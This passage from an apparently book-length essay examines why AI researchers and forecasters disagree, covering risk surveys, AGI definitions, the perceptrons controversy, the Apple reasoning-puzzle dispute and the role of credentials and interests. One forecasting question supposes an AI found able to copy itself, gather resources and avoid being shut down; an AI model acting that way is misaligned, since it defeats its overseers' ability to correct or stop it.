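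| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Some of the gap comes from how a catastrophe is defined. The groups' answers were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and included outcomes such as widespread misery or the loss of half the population. But they were still far apart on whether AI would kill most of humanity this century, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

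The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best ones into forecasting questions. People estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The most useful questions concern events that are reasonably likely and would change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. By the institute's measure, learning whether the event happens would give her about 5% as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of each group, the best question scored about that high or higher.

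One of the best questions for bringing the sceptics and the concerned group closer together was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance. If such an AI were found, the sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's would be 25%. If not, the concerned group's median would still be about 23%.

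Other popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether it would write published academic reviews and best-selling apps by itself.

The sceptics also had little reason to expect their low estimates to rise much. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%. If she did, her estimate should already be higher than 0.1%.

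Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to longer-term expectations. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to rely on theory.

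Both facts are true, so the dispute is about which one is the better guide to AI. This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. Sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are six such things and each has an independent 50% chance of happening, the risk is below 2%. Concerned participants said that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. With six such things and the same odds, the risk is above 98%. The calculation is the same, but the result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

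Each group also said it would follow its own experts. If highly respected alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend) changed their minds in the way the question described, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. If superforecasters changed theirs, the sceptics' median would rise to 1%. Nguyen's account of fields where outsiders can't check the experts similarly predicts that people with different views will trust different advisers.

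Researchers' beliefs may also be connected to what they want. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while people who never wanted anyone to build it rated it 1.8. Anyone who believes AI can always be turned off has a good reason to be less cautious, so this doesn't show that wishes are distorting beliefs. But it does mean a dispute about whether to build AGI can look purely technical.

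### When the words mean different things

Two researchers who give different dates for "AGI" in surveys might not disagree at all, because surveys define AGI in different ways. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used a definition that requires AI to beat a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A system could meet Field's definition and fail the institute's because it negotiated poorly or cost too much to run.

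Even careful survey designers can't always tell how much wording affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why researchers expected AI to master every occupation 69 years later than every task. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents how much those jobs involve.

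People may also disagree about how advanced the AI in a given description is. The institute's expert panel had to match AI in 2030 to one of three scenarios. In the slowest, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could make a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. Robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that this scenario was already close to AGI and that experts couldn't choose anything slower. One of the panel's researchers replied that the experts only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

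The post's author worried that these scenarios would pull people's answers upwards, and cited an earlier survey by the institute to show how sensitive answers can be. In that survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The panel's researcher thought this was mostly a problem with measuring very small probabilities, but accepted that wording always matters.

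Experts disagree even when the question is precise. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and mathematicians have solved only one of them. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. They may have interpreted "substantially help" differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

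### Disagreement and doubt

Researchers who argue in public often sound sure of themselves, but the panel's forecasts show a lot of private doubt. For many questions, each expert gave a middle estimate, a lower figure with a 25% chance of being too high, and an upper figure with a 25% chance of being too low. Experts who gave figures far apart were unsure. The spread of the whole panel's forecasts therefore comes partly from doubt within each person and partly from differences between people. If we measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, the two parts add up:

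total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's central forecasts

Suppose half of a panel expects AI to score about 60% on a test, the other half expects about 80%, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The variance between experts is also 100, because the two central forecasts are each 10 points from the overall mean of 70%. Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty therefore each account for half of the total variance.

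In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, differences between people accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts across its questions, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for 49%. The exact split depends on assumptions about how to reconstruct a full forecast from a few figures. A near-even split means that two experts' central forecasts typically differed by about as much as the standard deviation of each one's own forecast. An expert on this panel who called a typical colleague's forecast absurd would often be dismissing an outcome she herself considered fairly likely.

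The panelists' professions explained very little of their disagreement. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, and the differences between these groups' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant. This doesn't show that the groups were equally accurate.

The heads of leading AI companies expected much faster progress than the panel did, predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel may have had too few people who shared their view, because staff at the top laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, were over-represented, at 28% of those who answered compared with 14% of those invited. When the institute reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, the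 results changed little.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Another problem is that the question about the three scenarios asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each one was. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. It compares this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 49% chance might sensibly answer 0%.

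The institute later changed its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If the experts gave the *average* share they expected, 23% is also the chance that a randomly chosen panel member will choose it. But this estimate combines doubt about what AI will do with doubt about whether colleagues will agree on what it has done. It also relies on researchers being good at guessing what their colleagues think.

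AI researchers can misjudge what their colleagues believe. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, for their own opinions and for guesses about how many of their peers shared them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports that only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had guessed that 47% would. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought ideas from linguistics were important.

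A researcher who thinks nearly half of his field believes in scaling may feel that he has to attack the idea loudly, when only about one colleague in six (17%) holds it. Perhaps enthusiasts for scaling seem more numerous because they publish and post more than other people. Overestimating their numbers makes the field look more divided than it is, but it can't explain why the 17% and the others disagreed in the first place. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the survey's target group took part, so the respondents may also not have been typical of the group.

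Grace and colleagues found a possible example in 2023. They asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But in the same survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of those who blamed misunderstanding may not have realised how many of their colleagues were concerned. Or they may have been thinking only of the general public, since the question didn't specify whose concerns.

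### What a majority can show

People often cite a 2025 survey as evidence that large language models are a dead end. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. According to the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, 76% said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

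This is good evidence that many AI researchers doubt that scaling will be enough. Similarly, only 27% of respondents in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. The safety researchers expected more from existing methods, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for engineers, perhaps because people who expect the technology to work have more reason to worry about it.

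But the AAAI figure doesn't mean that scaling has a 76% chance of failing. Suppose 76% of the respondents think it has a 30% chance of success, and the other 24% think it has a 60% chance. That 76% would call success unlikely, though the group's average estimate is 37%. A reader who hears only that "most experts think it won't work" would probably guess a much lower chance.

The size of the survey doesn't by itself make the majority more likely to be right, either. If 475 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will almost certainly be right, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. AI researchers' errors also aren't independent. A large survey can accurately measure what researchers think, but only a record of past answers to similar questions can show how often they are right, and nobody has a record of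 predicting which methods lead to AGI.

Majority opinion can also change quickly. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. Those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds, but someone who treated the first date as settled would have been out of date within 14 months. The later survey had a narrower margin of error only because it had more respondents, and individual researchers still disagreed widely.

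Some differences are hard to connect with evidence about AI. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Either group could be right, but a poll's result depends partly on how many people from each group answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent opinions, from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In earlier surveys,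 experts had usually expected faster progress than superforecasters.

The panel had also answered one of the questions nine months earlier, rating how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups had seen the same new systems appear in between, which may have brought them together more than an argument would have. They could also both have moved towards the wrong answer, and nobody can check that until 2040.

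## How do credentials and interests shape disputes among AI researchers?

An expert's profession explains very little of what they forecast about AI, yet people in AI disputes often bring up who is a real researcher and who has something to sell. Sociological studies of similar arguments in other sciences suggest that credentials and interests influence which claims researchers take seriously, but are much poorer guides to which are true.

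### Who counts as a scientist?

Scientists sometimes describe science in a way that excludes a rival. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called this *boundary work* in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public money for research. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he described it as useful and based on observable facts. When he compared it with engineering, which had also produced many useful inventions, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake.

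Boundary work can also keep rivals out of a field, with labels such as "amateur" or "pseudo". In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used it against phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and he told his audiences to check for themselves. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the main British scientific association wouldn't let him form a phrenology section.

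The anatomists protected their own positions by excluding Combe, but they were also right about the bumps. Hamilton's experiments were a better argument than his challenge. Combe believed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. The experiments pointed the other way, and Combe retreated to calling phrenology only an "estimative" science. That result counts against phrenology whoever obtained it, while the weight of the anatomists' disapproval depends on how good their judgement was.

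Gieryn doesn't accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall could choose between two true descriptions.

AI researchers also define science and expertise in ways that can favor their own side. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote during an argument with Elon Musk on X that research isn't science unless it is published. That definition made Meta look good, because it was publishing a lot of its AI research while several of its rivals kept theirs secret. There is also a good reason for the definition, since outsiders can't check a result they can't see. Other people count only those who have trained a large model as experts. This excludes most academics, who can't afford to train one, but it also has some justification, because people who train models see failures that never appear in published papers.

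### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known case of AI researchers rejecting a rival approach concerns the *perceptron*, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. When it makes a mistake, it adjusts the weights. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the machine to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

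Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that perceptrons can't do some simple tasks. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when exactly one is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*.

- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* can't be negative.
- With one input at 1, the answer should be yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
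- With both inputs at 1, the total is *a* + *b*. This is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the machine answers yes when it should answer no.

No weights can solve this problem, however long the machine trains. Minsky and Papert also proved more general results, including that a perceptron can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its detectors covers the entire picture.

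An extra layer removes the first difficulty. Suppose the machine has an added unit that switches on only when both inputs are 1, and that unit has a weight of −2. If the other weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the machine gets all four cases right. But in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert's proof did not cover such networks. They wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

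Many people took Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as proof against neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, describes an official version in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that AI researchers had to abandon them. He thinks this version became accepted because symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for a computer to follow, had become the established approach, with its own funding and leaders. Researchers closer to the problem could interpret the book's proofs in several ways.

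It's hard to say how much damage was done by the official version, in which Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that neural networks were a dead end. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) examines how work ended in each of three groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to symbolic AI, before *Perceptrons* came out. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Computers were also far too slow for large networks. *Perceptrons* probably mattered most to students choosing a subject and officials deciding what to fund, because they were the least likely to check what it had proved.

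Research on neural networks revived in the 1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called back-propagation could train several layers. People then rewrote the official history, as Olazaran notes, and cast the book that had supposedly settled the question as the villain. The new version also contains exaggerations. An essay from Triple Ampersand (2020) repeats the common belief that the book led to some fifteen years without AI research, but research on symbolic AI continued throughout.

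Minsky and Papert had an interest in the outcome, because networks competed with their own programme for money and talent. Papert (1988) wrote that he was not a neutral observer and conceded that some hostility lay behind the book. Their interest gave readers a reason to be careful with the hunch, which rested on their judgement, but not to doubt the theorems, whose proofs are still correct.

### Did the models fail, or did the test?

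Researchers who disagree about what AI can do often also disagree about whether the test was fair. Harry Collins found the same problem among the physicists he studied for decades. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were bad. To know whether a detector worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves for it to find, and they needed a working detector to know that. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

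Physicists eventually rejected Weber's claim, but Collins argued that the experiments alone hadn't forced them to. The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, pointing out that Weber's critics had tested their detectors with pulses of known energy and had found mistakes in his analysis. Franklin's argument seems stronger, because a detector that responds well to known pulses is probably good, whatever it finds afterwards. The regress is a serious problem mainly when nobody has an independent check like that.

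In June 2025 six Apple researchers set off a similar argument about language models with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer, on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks nearly every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more disks they got nothing right.

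Two other results looked worse for the models. Near the size at which they failed, they wrote less working instead of more, although they had plenty of room. They also failed at about the same point when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt and the models only had to follow it. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

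Critics said the test was at fault. Knowing what the models could really do would help in judging whether the test was fair, but the test was supposed to measure that.

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The chatbot Claude Opus wrote most of it. One of its objections was that the answers were too long for the models to write out. Models write in *tokens*, which are pieces of words, and a move takes about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Apple's team later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain why models failed there. Lawsen suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and some did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But stopping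 early to save space doesn't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

Small errors might also add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never, even though it is equally good at every move. Apple's team tried to rule this out by rerunning one model, DeepSeek-R1, without the randomness normally used to choose words, and its accuracy still collapsed. This doesn't settle the question, because a model can make mistakes without randomness too.

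Their other figures are better evidence. If the first error comes at around move 40, the model gets about 2.5% of its moves wrong. At that rate it would solve five disks less than half the time, but Claude nearly always solved them. So the models seem to have made errors more often on larger puzzles, and Apple's team was right that something got worse.

The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple had tested models on six or more pairs with a boat for three people, which is impossible, and gave them no marks when they failed. In the revised paper, Apple's team dropped these cases, explaining that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem. They added that most of the models' failures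 had begun at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves.

In Madrid, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out length as the problem, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. In River Crossing, the model solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which are solvable but have very few solutions.

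This doesn't settle every detail, because it used only ten attempts at each size and a different model from Apple's, but it does show that the regress can be broken one piece at a time. Mathematicians had worked out, without using a language model, which River Crossing puzzles are solvable, so everyone could agree that part of the test was bad. Asking for a few moves at a time separated mistakes from failures caused by lack of space. *LEAD* (2026) later used Hanoi again but made the model write down the position after every move, which shows whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

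### Should a model be allowed to run a program?

Whether models should be allowed to answer with code is harder to settle this way. Lawsen asked four models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though he admitted he hadn't run enough trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare the critics to a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam when software could do it. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model by itself when the products people use can also run code.

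Models can do much better on long problems when they can run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small models solved a long problem by writing and running a program. When they could no longer run code, they got fewer than 1% of answers right, even though the working program was still in their context. On much longer problems, the larger model often succeeded after running code only once.

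So these models can't do long calculations alone, but they can with a computer. Someone deciding whether to use AI at work should care about what the models can do with a computer, while someone trying to learn what training has taught them should care about what they can do alone. No further experiment will show which of these people is measuring "reasoning", because they agree about what happens in both cases.

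### The few people who check

Collins used the term *core set* for the small group of scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute. These scientists usually know a result's weaknesses, while people further from the research see only the conclusion and are often more certain of it.

The Apple paper described its puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, but the creator of a tool for writing LinkedIn posts announced that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?*). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was less excited. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that he thought it resembled the many other trick questions that expose failings in language models.

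People on the other side were just as hasty, passing around Lawsen's reply as a refutation until he explained that he had meant it as a joke. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the reply error-ridden, which was fair, and said Apple's paper still looked "basically correct". He has been making the same criticism since 1998, which gives him deep knowledge of the subject and a stake in the answer.

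The people directly involved in a scientific dispute (the "core set") nearly always have both detailed knowledge and a stake in the outcome. Apple's researchers had a paper to defend, and AI companies had products. A listener who wants to hear from people who know the details therefore can't also insist that they be disinterested.

### Do eminent scientists hold back their rivals?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. People often use this to explain away a famous critic's objections. If Planck was right, a veteran's dismissal of a new idea would be weak evidence against it, because he would have dismissed it even if it were true.

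Historical tests give him only limited support. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those who still rejected it ten years later were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the differences between scientists. Among those who changed their minds, older scientists did so about as quickly as younger ones. A decade after that study, Peter Messeri examined the acceptance of continental drift and even found older scientists among the early converts.

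Opponents can slow a field down without being stubborn if other people prefer not to challenge them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect by studying what happens after a star scientist dies early. They compared the narrow subfields in which each star had worked with similar subfields whose star was still alive, because most fields grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a death.

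In a working-paper version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues report on 452 star life scientists who died. After a death, the star's former collaborators published far less in the subfield, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. The additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the subfield.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. Outsiders may stay out of a star's field because they expect hostile reviewers, but they may also think the star has the subject covered. The newcomers' high citation counts show that their work was influential, not that the star was wrong. The study covers biology and medicine, where researchers depend on grants and journals, whereas an AI researcher who disagrees with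 a famous colleague can post a paper the same day and may find a company willing to pay for the computers.

Some older AI researchers have held to their views, and others have changed them. Neural networks took over the field before Minsky, a prominent critic of them, died in 2016. Hinton was 75 when he said publicly that he had become much more worried about AI, and Douglas Hofstadter was 78 when he gave up his old view of it. Two famous cases of either kind aren't a fair sample, but these changes of mind show that an older critic may still reconsider.

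### Prizes, degrees and outsiders

Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969, the year *Perceptrons* came out. He suspected that networks with several layers were a sterile idea. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun proved him wrong and later won the same award.

People on every side use credentials as arguments. In 2023 a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war listed Hinton and Bengio first among its signatories. People who think the danger is exaggerated cite LeCun. Citing any of the three is reasonable, because their Turing Awards are good evidence that they aren't cranks, but the awards can't help a listener choose between them when they disagree.

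People cite missing credentials just as often. Enthusiasts object that Marcus trained as a psychologist and hasn't built a leading language model. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than twenty years that AI catastrophe is likely, and people who find it implausible point out that he never went to high school or university. When Lawsen's reply spread, Kellogg (2025) called him a "non-researcher" in *Bluesky Thread* but accepted that he had found real problems with Apple's paper.

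A missing degree is some evidence against a speaker's claim if the listener knows nothing else about the speaker, because most people without training who make confident claims about a technical subject are wrong. It is much weaker evidence against someone who has published on the subject for decades, since the listener could check what that person got right and wrong. How much credentials matter also depends on the claim. Marcus doesn't need to have trained a model to report that one miscounted trophies, and anyone could repeat the test. His lack of practice would matter more if he predicted which training method would fail.

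Some listeners dismiss insiders at AI companies because they have something to sell, and outsiders because they don't know what goes on inside the companies. These objections cover nearly everybody, so a listener who uses both can almost always find a reason to ignore someone she disagrees with. She can test herself by asking whether she would raise the same objection to an ally.

### Who gains from being believed?

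Experts on both sides of the dispute over how soon human-like AI will arrive have commercial interests. Mint names LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among those who think it is a long way off, and Hinton, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman among those who expect it soon. It lists a company for each of them except Hinton. Amodei, Altman and Suleyman run AI companies or divisions and benefit if investors agree with them. On the other side, LeCun is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing an alternative to language models, and Li runs a start-up.

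Employees who own shares in an AI company get richer when people believe in its models. Marcus has written books and a popular newsletter criticising the approach behind these models, and would lose some of his audience if he announced that it had worked. Academics have grants and students tied to a method. Researchers who study the dangers of AI find it easier to raise money when people are afraid. Shares in a leading AI company can be worth far more than a book contract, but some people may find it harder to give up a reputation built over thirty years than to give up money.

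Interests matter because they can lead people to make the same claim whether or not it is true. Suppose an employee with shares has a 95% chance of saying that a new model works if it does, and a 70% chance of saying so if it doesn't. Her announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so a listener who thought the model had a 50% chance of working should raise that only to 58%. If she says instead that it doesn't work, the listener should lower it to 14%. Her interest means she would rarely say that about a model that worked, so her criticism is stronger evidence than her praise. For the same reason, Hofstadter's reversal counted for more than another enthusiast's praise.

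Some people have been willing to give up a great deal to say what they think. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is excellent evidence that he believed his warnings about AI, but much weaker evidence that they were correct, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

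Goldman lists a speaker's interests among five kinds of evidence for a listener who can't judge the arguments. Those interests don't weaken an argument that she can check for herself, but they can affect which results she sees. A company may run a benchmark in several set-ups and publish only the best result, and a critic may try a hundred questions and publish only the ten that the model failed. Even if every published result is accurate, she needs to ask what else they tried, and she again depends on their honesty for the answer.

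Lawsen's reply to Apple made one claim that anyone can check and another that depended more on trusting him. Readers had good reason to be wary, because he wrote the reply as a joke, he wasn't an academic expert, and his co-author was a chatbot from Anthropic, which also made one of the models Apple had tested. But a short program can confirm that six pairs can't cross the river in a boat for three, by searching all 8,192 ways to place 12 people and a boat on two banks. Lawsen also claimed that four models did very well with 15 disks, but he didn't say how many times he had tried, so a reader had to take his word for it or run the test again.
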